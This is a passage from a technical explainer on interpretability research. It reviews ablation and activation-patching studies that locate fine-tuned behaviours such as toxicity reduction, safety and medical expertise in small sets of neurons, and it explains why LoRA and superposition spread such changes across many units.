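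For written answers, both models have to process the same text at every step. If each wrote its own answer, the answers would soon differ, and the researcher would be copying activations computed from different text. As with silencing, a large effect would not show that training stored the knowledge in those units.

Even a clean result supports only limited conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers often describe an intervention's effect as though it showed what would have happened in one particular case, a claim that requires a model of how the internal variables depend on one another. Evidence about one input also doesn't establish a general claim such as "layer 5 encodes location". An average over many reactor questions can show that certain units affect the answers, but not why the model gave a particular answer.

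### Comparisons and the explanations they exclude

A fall in the score has several possible explanations, and each calls for its own comparison:

| Comparison | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Random sets of the same size | Silencing any units in that number does as much harm |
| Sets from the same layers with similar activation sizes | Silencing any equally active units does as much harm |
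| Units chosen in the same way for another subject | Any units that the rule favours matter for this subject |
| The same units, tested on other tasks | The units matter for nearly everything the model does |
| New questions | The effect depends on the questions used for selection |

Random sets of neurons are the easiest control to run, but they can be too weak. Many neurons are close to zero on most inputs, so silencing them does almost nothing. A rule that tends to pick active neurons will therefore beat random selection even if it finds nothing specific to the subject. Comparing against random neurons with similar activation sizes is fairer.

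*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) applies several of these controls to GPT-2 small. The study selected five of the model's 144 attention heads on one set of copying problems, silenced them on another, and compared the effect with 1,000 random draws and 1,000 draws matched by layer. The chosen heads had a clearly larger effect than either group, with p = 0.001. This is about the smallest value that 1,000 draws can give, because the usual formula is

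$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of draws with at least as large an effect}}{1+\text{number of draws}}$$

The study still did not find robust evidence that the heads were specific to copying. The model already performed very poorly on the comparison task, so its score could not fall much further. A good comparison task needs as much room for its score to fall as the main task has.

The same study reports an implementation error much like the one in Lee's hook. Zeroing entries in an attention block's final output does not isolate a head, because that output already mixes the contributions of all the block's heads. Adding comparison sets cannot correct this error, because the researcher would silence the wrong kind of unit in those sets too.

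### Medical models: a large loss without a comparison

Tanwar and colleagues silenced the most active MLP neurons in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models and tested them on medical questions and writing tasks. Silencing the top 1 percent lowered performance by an average of 20 percent from its original level. Silencing the top 5 percent lowered it by 62.6 percent, and silencing all the active neurons lowered it by 93 percent. They conclude that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information.

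The reported results include no comparison with random sets of neurons and no tests on other subjects, so they cannot justify calling the silenced neurons "medical". The neurons most active on medical articles probably include many that help with any English text. Silencing every active neuron would probably ruin almost any ability.

Fine-tuning also added much less than silencing removed. The medical Llama model averaged 72.4 percent on ten multiple-choice and classification tests, compared with 69.5 percent for its base model. If silencing lowered this model's score by the average 20 percent, the model would lose about 14 points, nearly five times what it gained from fine-tuning. Most of that loss would have to come from abilities the base model already had.

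Even the size of the gain is uncertain. In another experiment, Tanwar and colleagues subtracted the entire weight change from the medical Llama model, which restores the base model. It scored 25.3 percent on the same ten tests. They prompted it in the same way as the fine-tuned model, which may explain the low score. Measured against this score, fine-tuning added 47 points instead of 3, and a loss of 14 points would be about 30 percent of the gain. Researchers who report a share of the gain therefore have to use the same prompt for both models, and should also report the base model's score with a prompt that suits it.

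Silencing the most active 1 percent of neurons harmed the fine-tuned models less than their base models, especially in the Llama family. If those neurons held most of what fine-tuning added, the opposite would be more likely, because silencing them would remove both what they contributed before fine-tuning and what fine-tuning added to them.

### Mixture-of-experts models: the right neurons, but right for what?

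Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ran the random comparison missing from the medical study. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers scored each neuron by its activation, the weight the router gave its expert, and the length of its write vector, combined over all the tokens in a text sample. They scored the neurons separately for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, then silenced the top-scoring 10 percent in every layer for one domain at a time.

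Silencing the coding neurons reduced scores on two programming tests to 0.4 percent or less in all six models, some of which had scored above 90 percent. Silencing the mathematics neurons reduced scores on a test of school-level problems to about 1 percent or less. Removing the 10 percent of neurons with the lowest scores across domains changed these results by less than five points, and removing a random 10 percent lowered results by at most 15.9 points on any test. The number of silenced neurons therefore can't explain the large drops.

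General damage to the model might still explain the drop in performance. The scoring rule favours neurons that write strongly to the residual stream, so silencing the top 10 percent removes far more from the stream than silencing a random 10 percent would. The researchers also kept neurons in a domain's set when other domains used them too, and tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching domain. A model that could no longer write coherent text would fail every programming problem, even if it had lost no knowledge of programming.

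In the same study, removing a random 25 percent of Qwen3's neurons cut both programming scores and one mathematics score to 0.6 percent or less. On WinoGrande, where the model chooses between two readings of a sentence, it scored only 13 points lower after the random removal than after removal of the lowest-ranked 25 percent. Long answers give a damaged model many more chances to go wrong, so a score near zero on a task that requires them is poor evidence that the silenced neurons were specific to that task.

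The format of the questions also mattered. Silencing the neurons selected on Chinese multiple-choice questions lowered Qwen3.5's score on one Chinese exam from 84.4 to 37.4 percent, while silencing those selected on Chinese writing tasks lowered it only to 76.8 percent. The exam was also multiple-choice, so much of the larger loss may reflect the format rather than knowledge of Chinese.

Silencing its medical neurons appeared to make an older Qwen model better at medicine. Its score on PubMedQA, where the answers are yes, no or maybe, rose from 14.6 to 46.4 percent. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, and silencing changed which answer it gave most often. Zhou and colleagues excluded the result for this reason. The same kind of shift can lower a score without any loss of knowledge, so it helps to check which answers changed as well as how many were correct.

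### Culture neurons: testing each set on every culture

In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) tested each set of neurons on other subjects too. They collected text from six cultures, each associated with a different language, and picked neurons that fired for only a few of the cultures. They used 10 million tokens per culture to select the neurons and a separate 100,000 to test them.

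The measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. In four models, silencing a culture's neurons raised perplexity mainly on text from that culture and very little on text from the others. Silencing random sets of the same number of neurons had a negligible effect. These results rule out general damage much more convincingly than the mixture-of-experts experiment does.

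Separating culture from language is harder, because a model that can no longer process Persian well will also do worse on Persian proverbs. Namazifard and Galke identified language-specific neurons using Wikipedia text and excluded them from the sets of culture neurons. On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons remained, and silencing these "pure" culture neurons had about 76.3 percent of the effect of silencing the full set in Llama 3.1 8B.

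That figure depends on the cutoff for language-specific neurons. The researchers counted only the most selective 1 percent, so a neuron that just missed the cutoff could stay in a "pure" culture set. Perplexity also measures how well the model predicts wording, which could get worse without the model forgetting any facts. The experiment with English-language questions about 25 cultures avoided confusing language with culture and didn't rely on perplexity, but its results varied more between models.

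### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues made the most thorough comparison between domains. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used attribution to find the 0.1 percent of MLP neurons whose activity most supported the right answer (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They then replaced those neurons' values with their values from another input while the model worked on a different task.

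Silencing the neurons for one task lowered accuracy on another by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. The neurons for language tasks were the most selective. Silencing them lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in other domains. Silencing the neurons for social reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

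Within each model, every set was the same size and came from the same selection rule, so sets from other domains are a stricter control than random ones. Testing on a different task also guards against neurons that matter only for the examples used to select them. But some tasks within a domain are very similar, such as the same kind of addition written in digits and in words, and several physical reasoning tasks share a prompt template. Part of the loss within a domain may come from these similarities.

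The number of neurons strongly affects how specific the damage looks. In Qwen2.5-32B, the average losses were:

| Share of neurons replaced | Loss on the same domain | Loss on other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

Silencing a larger set of neurons does more damage everywhere, and the ratio between the two losses falls from about 13 to less than 3. The medical study silenced 1 and 5 percent of neurons, chosen by a rule that doesn't account for how much each one affects the answer, so its losses could well have extended to other subjects.

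These experiments are good evidence that some neurons matter much more for one kind of task than for another. They do not test whether fine-tuning created that difference, because Han and colleagues compared tasks within finished models. A neuron that is important for arithmetic in a finished model may have been just as important before fine-tuning.

### A few units that nearly everything depends on

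Some units have very large effects without holding any particular knowledge. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal would break the model. They added noise to the model's input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and silenced them in that order until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

Silencing three units was enough to severely disrupt Qwen2.5-72B, raising its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000, and three were also enough in Gemma 7B. In three models with 70 to 72 billion weights, silencing between three and seven units cut scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered science, mathematics, programming, factual questions and instruction following.

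A narrow test would give a very different impression of the same units. Silencing three units in a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion weights lowered the probability the model gave to "Paris" as the capital of France to 0.000005. Someone who had tested only geography might conclude that the units stored the names of capital cities.

Comparing vital units with random ones would make it easier to mistake them for units that hold specialised knowledge. When Qin and colleagues silenced up to 1,000 random units in the large models, perplexity rose only gradually. Ranking units by activation size also failed to find the vital ones. Silencing a vital set would therefore do far more damage than silencing random units, and might do more than silencing units matched for activation size. Questions on other subjects would immediately show that the damage was general.

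This matters for research on fine-tuning because a search like Lee's could pick out a vital unit in another model. The vital units are mostly output coordinates of an MLP block's last matrix and cluster in the first and last layers, and Lee searched the same kind of unit in the last layer. Lee's six are clearly not vital in this sense, since the model kept most of its gain without them. Qin and colleagues found the same vital units in models before and after fine-tuning, so their importance does not show that the new training put anything there.

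They argue that these units are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. That rules out rounding errors as the cause, but the units could still have unusually large activations that later layers rely on. Replacing each activation with its average would help test this. If the model then worked normally, the collapse would have come from removing a near-constant value, and the units would carry little information about the text.

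## How much of a trained behaviour small sets of units carry

Lee's six units accounted for about 9 percent of the gain from fine-tuning. For other behaviours, researchers have reported shares from less than 1 percent to more than 100 percent. Yang and colleagues found both extremes in a single study of toxic language.

### A few toxic neurons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Yang and colleagues applied DPO to GPT-2 Medium, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. They gave each model 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and a separate classifier scored the toxicity of their output from 0 to 1. DPO lowered the average score from about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.25.

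In 2024, Andrew Lee (not the Andrew Lee who wrote the reactor study) and colleagues argued that DPO does this in GPT-2 mainly by damping a few "toxic neurons", whose write vectors push the model towards swear words and insults. Lee also co-wrote the newer study, which tests that account.

To find toxic neurons, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the residual stream separating toxic comments from harmless ones. They selected the 256 neurons whose write vectors aligned most closely with this direction. They then replaced these neurons' activations in the original model with their average activations after DPO. They also tried a smaller set, limited to neurons whose write vectors promote at least one recognisably toxic token.

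| | GPT-2 | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.488 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.191 | 0.241 | 0.245 |
| Original model with 256 neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.455 | 0.488 | 0.482 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 16.5% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Share from the smaller set | 19.7% (59 neurons) | 0.6% (14) | 2.0% (7) | 0.4% (3) |

For the 256 neurons in GPT-2, the share is (0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210), or 23.9 percent. The earlier account was therefore partly right about GPT-2, the model it was based on, but it explains very little of what DPO does in Llama or Gemma.

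Yang and colleagues chose the 256 neurons by the direction of their write vectors, not by how much their activations changed, so these results do not directly test the reactor study's selection rule. Direction and activation change were almost uncorrelated in all four models (0.001 to 0.004). Lee's rule uses only the activation change, while the toxic-neuron account uses only a stand-in for sensitivity. A neuron whose write vector points along the toxic direction contributes nothing to the reduction in toxicity if DPO does not change its activation.

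### Four larger groups

Yang and colleagues then looked at both factors together. They measured how much each neuron writes along the toxic direction:

$$c_i=a_i\,(v_i\cdot w)$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's average activation, $v_i$ its write vector and $w$ the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. After DPO, this contribution was lower in 52 to 58 percent of neurons and higher in the rest. The researchers sorted the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups:

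| Write vector | Activation before DPO | Change in activation that lowers toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises towards zero or above |

Neurons in the last group add to toxicity even though their write vectors point away from it, because their activations are negative. About 87 percent of GPT-2's neurons have negative average activations. The last group makes up half of the neurons whose contribution to toxicity fell. The earlier account considered only the first group, which makes up 7 percent of the neurons whose contribution fell.

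The researchers patched the groups into the original models one after another. The published scores give these shares of DPO's reduction:

| Groups patched | GPT-2 | Mistral | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity, positive | 41% | 2% | 3% | 7% |
| Plus away from toxicity, negative | 98% | 63% | 12% | 62% |
| Plus towards toxicity, negative | 105% | 85% | 41% | 74% |
| All four | 121% | 117% | 85% | 94% |
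| Neurons in all four groups | 57,501 | 238,236 | 239,460 | 123,898 |

(The paper gives Mistral's toxicity after DPO as 0.191 in one place and 0.221 in another. The second figure would raise the share for all four groups to 129 percent.)

On average, each of the 256 toxic-aligned neurons still contributed 13 to 131 times as much to the reduction as each neuron in the four groups, depending on the model. But there were too few of them to account for most of the reduction.

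The trained behaviour also cannot be divided neatly among the groups, because each group's share may depend on the order in which they were patched. In Llama, the four groups are almost equal in size, but the first one patched added 3 percentage points and the last added 44.

### Shares above 100 percent

A share above 100 percent looks impossible, but it follows from patching only the helpful changes. Suppose training lowers toxicity by 0.40 through some neurons and raises it by 0.10 through others. The net reduction is 0.30, so copying only the helpful changes achieves 0.40 / 0.30, or 133 percent of it. In general, if the helpful changes lower toxicity by $H$ and the unhelpful ones raise it by $U$, and the effects add up, then

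$$\text{share}=\frac{H}{H-U}$$

Yang and colleagues checked this explanation by patching the other neurons, whose contribution to toxicity had risen. Toxicity increased in every model, from 0.545 to 0.853 in GPT-2 and by between 0.04 and 0.20 in the other three.

A set chosen for its helpful changes will therefore tend to look better than a neutral one. In GPT-2, the helpful neurons lowered toxicity by 0.406 and the unhelpful ones raised it by 0.308. If these effects were additive, patching both halves together would lower toxicity by 0.098, or 29 percent of what DPO achieved. The same calculation gives 12 percent for Gemma, 70 for Llama and 84 for Mistral. The effects may well not be additive, but the helpful neurons' 121 percent in GPT-2 still doesn't mean that the MLP neurons explain everything DPO did. Patching every MLP neuron at once would be a fairer test.

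Holding more than half of the MLP neurons at fixed averages also stops them from responding to the input, which could lower toxicity by itself. The two halves gave opposite results, so this is unlikely to explain the whole effect, and the patched models predicted ordinary text about as well as before. Holding the same neurons at their pre-DPO averages would show how much the lack of response to the input contributes.

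In a further experiment, the researchers took the 55 percent of neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction or its opposite and, without using the activations from DPO, changed each neuron's activation by 1 percent in whichever way should reduce toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, though the models' text overlapped somewhat less with Wikipedia sentences. Very small changes can therefore have a large effect if they are spread over enough neurons.

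The four groups include every neuron whose contribution fell, however slightly, so the smallest set that could match DPO may be far smaller than the four groups together. The results therefore don't show that toxicity reduction needs half of the network.

### Safety neurons chosen by change

Chen and colleagues found that 3 to 6 percent of neurons could carry most of a similar behaviour. They also selected neurons by activation change, so this is the most encouraging result for Lee's rule.

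They fine-tuned three models on ordinary conversations, then used DPO to make their answers less harmful. They ranked neurons by the root mean square change in activation during the DPO stage and kept the top 20,000. As the conversation-trained model wrote each token, they replaced these neurons' activations with those from the DPO model. A separate model rated the answers on a harmfulness scale, where lower is safer. The test prompts came from a different dataset than the prompts used to select the neurons.

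| Model | Share of neurons patched | Cost before DPO | Cost with neurons patched | Cost after DPO | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Patching the neurons supplied 81 percent of the safety gain that DPO gave Gemma. Gemma scored −8.2 before DPO, −12.6 with patching and −13.6 after DPO. Chen and colleagues say that patching recovers over 90 percent of DPO's safety performance, which is true of the raw scores (−12.6 is 93 percent of −13.6) but includes the −8.2 that Gemma scored before DPO. On three other collections of harmful prompts, patching supplied 67 to 104 percent of DPO's gain across the three models.

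Random sets of neurons with the same number in each layer had no effect. Sets of 20,000 from further down the ranking quickly became less effective, so the size of the change helped identify which neurons mattered. The selection was also stable, with more than 95 percent overlap when the researchers repeated the training with five different random seeds.

Lee's study differs in ways that make a high share less likely. Most obviously, Lee kept six units instead of 20,000. In Llama 2, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1, but safety kept improving gradually as the researchers patched many more. In addition, Chen and colleagues' training only rescaled MLP activations, so everything DPO taught the model had to act through the MLP neurons, whereas Lee's LoRA training could also work through the attention blocks.

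When Chen and colleagues trained separate models to be more helpful, about 15,000 of the neurons they selected were among the 20,000 they had selected for safety. Copying these shared neurons' activations from a helpful model into a safe one made the safe model more helpful but less safe. The same neurons served both purposes at different activations, so an inspector could not use a list of "safety neurons" to tell whether the model was safe.

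### Grafting a few thousand weights

An older experiment found far greater concentration by looking at individual weights. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on 13 tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then copied the fine-tuned values of a few weights into the original model, a step they call grafting:

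$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\gamma\odot\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}+(1-\gamma)\odot\theta_{\text{original}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all the model's weights, $\gamma$ is a mask with a 1 for each weight to copy and a 0 for every other weight, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

In the version of the experiment with more training data, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 percent of the total, kept at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on every task. On film reviews, accuracy was 92.3 percent after full fine-tuning and 92.4 percent after grafting. On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the figures were 88.0 and 84.7 percent.

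These are shares of accuracy, which overstate how much of the gain from fine-tuning the graft recovered, because even guessing earns some accuracy. If the original model scored 50 percent on the question task, as it would by guessing, grafting recovered (84.7 − 50) / (88.0 − 50), or 91 percent of the gain. Panigrahi and colleagues measured the share of the gain when they trained one model on eight tasks together. Combining the masks for a group of tasks recovered around 70 percent of the gain on those tasks, while unrelated tasks benefited much less.

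Their choice of weights is particularly relevant to Lee's rule. They started with the weights that had changed most in fine-tuning, then trained the mask for 100 steps to improve performance on the task. Without this training, copying only the weights that had changed most gave much lower accuracy when the set was small. The trained mask kept many of those weights, so the size of the change was a useful starting point, but the high share depended on selecting weights for performance.

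When weights are selected for performance, the mask itself could encode part of the task, because a choice of 8,500 weights out of 85 million can hold roughly 125,000 bits of information. Training a mask in the same way over random weight changes of the same size would show how much of the accuracy comes from the selection.

How concentrated the trained behaviour was also depended on the training algorithm. The experiments above used plain stochastic gradient descent. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained on a single task with AdamW, a variant of Adam, no small graft performed well unless they added a penalty for changing the weights. Models trained with AdamW on several tasks at once had small, effective grafts. Even a very small graft may involve many neurons, because 8,500 weights can belong to thousands of them.

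### Circuits of 100 to 200 neurons

A few hundred neurons can be enough for a narrow behaviour that a model learned in its original training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". About 100 MLP neurons were enough to control this choice. With about 200, or 0.04 percent of the model's neurons, the circuit performed almost perfectly on two tests:

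- **Faithfulness.** Replace every neuron outside the circuit with its average activation. The preference for the right verb should survive.
- **Completeness.** Replace the neurons inside the circuit with their averages. The preference should be as weak as when every neuron is replaced.

Both tests use a formula like the one for the share of the gain, but zero corresponds to the model with all of its MLP neurons held at their averages, rather than to the model before fine-tuning. A score near 100 percent therefore means that the circuit carries nearly all of what the MLP neurons contribute to agreement. It does not measure how much any later training added. The researchers also counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so 200 nodes may involve fewer than 200 different neurons.

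Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. Estimating attribution more accurately produced circuits with fewer neurons. The choice of unit made an even larger difference, as circuits built from output coordinates, the kind of unit Lee probably silenced, needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built from neurons. So even if a few neurons account for much of the reactor model's gain, a search among output coordinates could easily miss them.

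A single neuron can also have a large effect. The researchers tested an instruction-tuned version of Llama on 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For most questions, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 could change the top answer from the capital to the state. They found this neuron by attribution, tracing which neurons contributed to the answer.

### Repairing a model trained on bad advice

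Changing a few units can also reverse some behaviours acquired in fine-tuning. An exploratory experiment in 2026 used a Qwen2.5 7B model that had been trained with LoRA to give harmful medical advice. Copying the activations of 17 of its 784 attention heads from the original model mostly repaired it. On 36 new medical questions, a language model judging blind rated 30 of the original model's answers safe, 3 of the fine-tuned model's and 27 of the repaired model's. The repair therefore restored 24 of the 27 safe answers lost in fine-tuning, or 89 percent. Unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1, the same number as in the original model.

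The search tested units one at a time on multiple-choice medical questions, then built a set from those with the largest effects. It kept a unit only if adding it improved the set's overall results without harming answers to science questions too much. A similar search found 14 units in a Llama 3.1 8B model that restored 16 of 21 lost safe answers. Removing a single direction, the average difference between the two models' activations, was much less effective in Qwen, where it raised the number of safe answers to only 10 out of 36.

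These samples are small, and the experiment used only one random seed. The 17 heads also shifted the model's preferences on science questions unrelated to medical advice far more than 17 random units did, although the model still answered those questions correctly.

Adding three examples of safe answers to the prompt raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 23 without changing the model. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept most of the knowledge it needed to give good advice, so the behaviour was easy to repair because the repair only had to make the model use that knowledge again.

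Attention heads that can restore a behaviour may not be where training changed it. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of several models. In one task, Llama 3.2 3B had to answer entirely in capital letters. Copying activations from the instruction-tuned model into the base model identified attention heads in the middle layers, while copying individual units' weights identified mainly neurons in earlier layers. The two sets overlapped little.

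Silencing a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it. The early neurons had larger effects in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that the heads collect and pass on a signal that the neurons produce. The 17 heads in the medical model could be doing the same. If so, they would be good targets for intervention but would reveal little about what fine-tuning changed.

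A few heads can also control a behaviour that comes entirely from the prompt. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studies how wrongly labelled examples in a prompt lead Pythia-1B, a small language model, to give wrong labels. Copying one head's output from a run with correctly labelled examples into the run with wrongly labelled ones closed 16.7 percent of the gap between the two runs, and copying the outputs of four heads closed 87.6 percent.

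A learned change can also be compact while spread across many neurons. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying activations from a fine-tuned model along 16 directions at one layer gave the base model 91 to 94 percent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. The base model already scored 36.3 percent, so copying recovered a somewhat smaller share of the improvement from fine-tuning. Each direction can combine every coordinate of the residual stream, so a search for individual units might find nothing exceptional.

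### What separates high shares from low

The shares below do not all measure the same thing, but together they show which conditions tend to produce a high one.

| Behaviour | Units | Selection rule | Intervention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about reactors (Lee) | 6 output coordinates, 0.5% of the last layer's | Change in average activation | Set to zero | 9% of the gain lost |
| Less toxic text (Yang and colleagues) | 256 neurons, 0.06–0.26% | Alignment with a toxic direction | Copy averages from after DPO | 2.5–24% of the reduction |
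| Less toxic text (Yang and colleagues) | 57,501–239,460 neurons, 52–58% | Lower contribution to toxicity after DPO | Copy averages from after DPO | 85–121% of the reduction |
| Safer answers (Chen and colleagues) | 20,000 neurons, 2.9–5.7% | Root mean square change in activation | Copy activations from after DPO | 81–102% of the gain |
| Text classification (Panigrahi and colleagues) | Under 8,500 weights, 0.01% | Mask trained on the task | Copy fine-tuned weights | At least 95% of accuracy |
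| Subject–verb agreement (Arora and colleagues) | About 200 neurons, 0.04% | Attribution | Average all other neurons | Nearly 100% of the MLP neurons' effect |
| Safe medical advice | 17 attention heads, 2% | Search by effect on answers | Copy activations from the original model | 89% of lost safe answers restored |

The smallest sets that carry a high share of a trained behaviour all come from searches that used each unit's effect on the output. Panigrahi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the selection method matters, because they compared a trained mask with the most-changed weights in the same model. Ranking units by how much they changed worked for Chen and colleagues, but they used thousands of times as many units as Lee kept.

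Nine percent is a lot for six units. That is 1.5 percent each, while the 256 toxic-aligned neurons in GPT-2 averaged less than 0.1 percent. The comparison favours Lee's units, because each is an output coordinate that combines many neurons, and zeroing it does more than undo fine-tuning. The share is low only relative to the claim that these units hold the model's expertise.

The share a small set of units carries also depends on the kind of behaviour. Choosing between "has" and "have" is a single decision, and giving safe or harmful advice is largely a choice between two ways of using the same knowledge. A few units can act as a switch in such cases, but a switch can't supply the different words needed to answer hundreds of different questions about reactors. Even when the behaviour is simple, a small set may not carry a high share of it, as with the 256 toxic-aligned neurons.

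Lee's model probably learned a brief style, which might depend on a switch, and perhaps some facts. To measure the two separately, Lee could rank all of the model's neurons by attribution, once for answer length and once for factual correctness. Restoring the base model's activations in the top 6, 60, 600 and 6,000 neurons of each ranking would show how much of each change those neurons account for. If 60 neurons accounted for half of the gain in correct answers, and random sets of 60 for almost none, an inspector would have few enough neurons to monitor. If it took 6,000, monitoring only a few would miss most of what the model had learned.

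## Why fine-tuning spreads its changes over many units

In the toxicity experiments, a trained behaviour came from small changes, some of them opposing others, across more than half of a model's neurons. Such a spread is likely because LoRA's formula distributes an update over a whole layer, and because language models already seem to store much of their knowledge in combinations of neurons before fine-tuning.

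### A low-rank update reaches every unit

Lee chose LoRA partly because it trains only a few parameters, which Lee expected to make "activation shifts easier to trace". But few trained parameters do not mean few changed units. In the formula from Hu and colleagues, LoRA changes output $i$ of a weight matrix, for a given input $x$, by

$$\Delta h_i=\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{k=1}^{r}B_{ik}\,z_k,\qquad z=Ax$$

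The $r$ numbers in $z$ depend on the input but are the same for every unit. Row $i$ of $B$ determines how much each one changes unit $i$. Lee used $r=8$ and $\alpha=16$, so the adapter on an MLP block's last matrix changes all 1,152 output coordinates using eight shared numbers, each multiplied by $\alpha/r=2$. Two matrices compute the hidden neurons' activations, and each has its own adapter, so sixteen shared numbers change all 6,912 activations. Changes carried forward from earlier layers are additional.

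The update leaves a unit unchanged on every input only if the unit's whole row of $B$ is zero. $B$ starts at zero, but training soon makes its entries nonzero. The gradient for row $i$ is the loss's sensitivity to unit $i$ multiplied by $z$, so training changes the row of every unit that affects the loss. AdamW, the optimiser Lee used, also divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size. In the first step, this moves nearly every entry of $B$ by about the same distance, however strongly or weakly its unit affects the loss. After that, the entries whose gradients keep the same sign move furthest. This may be one reason small grafts failed in the single-task RoBERTa models trained with AdamW but worked in those trained with plain gradient descent.

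Low rank and sparsity are separate properties. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix filled with ones has rank 1 and no zeros. A matrix of the same size with ones only on its diagonal has the full rank of 1,000, and 99.9 percent of its entries are zero.

### Five units and one learned number

Suppose a rank-1 adapter writes to five units whose activations were all zero before fine-tuning. $B$ is a single column, say (3, 2, −2, 2, 2), and $z$ is a single number. On a question where $z=1$, the five activations equal the column. Suppose also that a later layer reads the change along the same direction by multiplying each activation by the matching entry of the column, adding the products and dividing by the column's Euclidean length, which is 5.

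| Units silenced | Activations | Reading | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 2, −2, 2, 2) | 5.0 | 100% |
| Unit 1 | (0, 2, −2, 2, 2) | 3.2 | 64% |
| Unit 2 | (3, 0, −2, 2, 2) | 4.2 | 84% |
| Units 1 and 2 | (0, 0, −2, 2, 2) | 2.4 | 48% |

Unit 1 changed most and matters most, but silencing it leaves nearly two thirds of the learned signal in place. How much remains depends on which units the later layer uses. If that layer used only unit 1, silencing the unit would remove the whole signal.

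The five units also all carry the same information, the value of $z$, so giving each its own role would serve no purpose. Lee's rank-8 adapter is less extreme, but its direct effect on each of the six selected coordinates is still a mixture of the same eight numbers. This is another reason to doubt that one coordinate handles procedures and another terminology.

In a larger layer, each unit holds a smaller share of a learned direction. If the direction's entries were normally distributed, like the random draws behind the elbow, the six largest of 1,152 would hold about 5 percent of its squared length, so silencing them would leave about 95 percent of the reading. Lee's six units accounted for 9 percent of the gain in BLEU. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because BLEU need not fall in proportion to the reading, but losing 9 percent of the gain is not surprising if the six are just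 the largest entries of a change that covers the whole layer.

Very small changes add up to a large one only if they are coordinated. If each of 6,912 neurons raises a reading by 0.001, the total is 6.9, whereas changes of the same size with random signs would typically total about 0.08 in either direction. LoRA tends to coordinate the changes because the same few numbers determine all of them.

### Superposition

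Even without LoRA, we would have reason to expect specialised knowledge to involve many neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) use "feature" to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being written in French. A model may need to represent far more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction across several neurons, which researchers call superposition.

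Two neurons can hold three features if the features' directions are as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees to one another. For example, "pump" could be (1, 0), "valve" (−0.5, 0.87) and "turbine" (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two activations by the feature's direction, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. When only a pump appears in the text, the pump reading is 1 and the other two are zero, as they should be. When a pump and a valve appear together, each of their readings falls to 0.5. When all three appear, the activations cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

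Silencing a neuron in this model has a different effect on each feature:

| Feature present | Intact reading | Neuron 1 silenced | Neuron 2 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Valve | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Turbine | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

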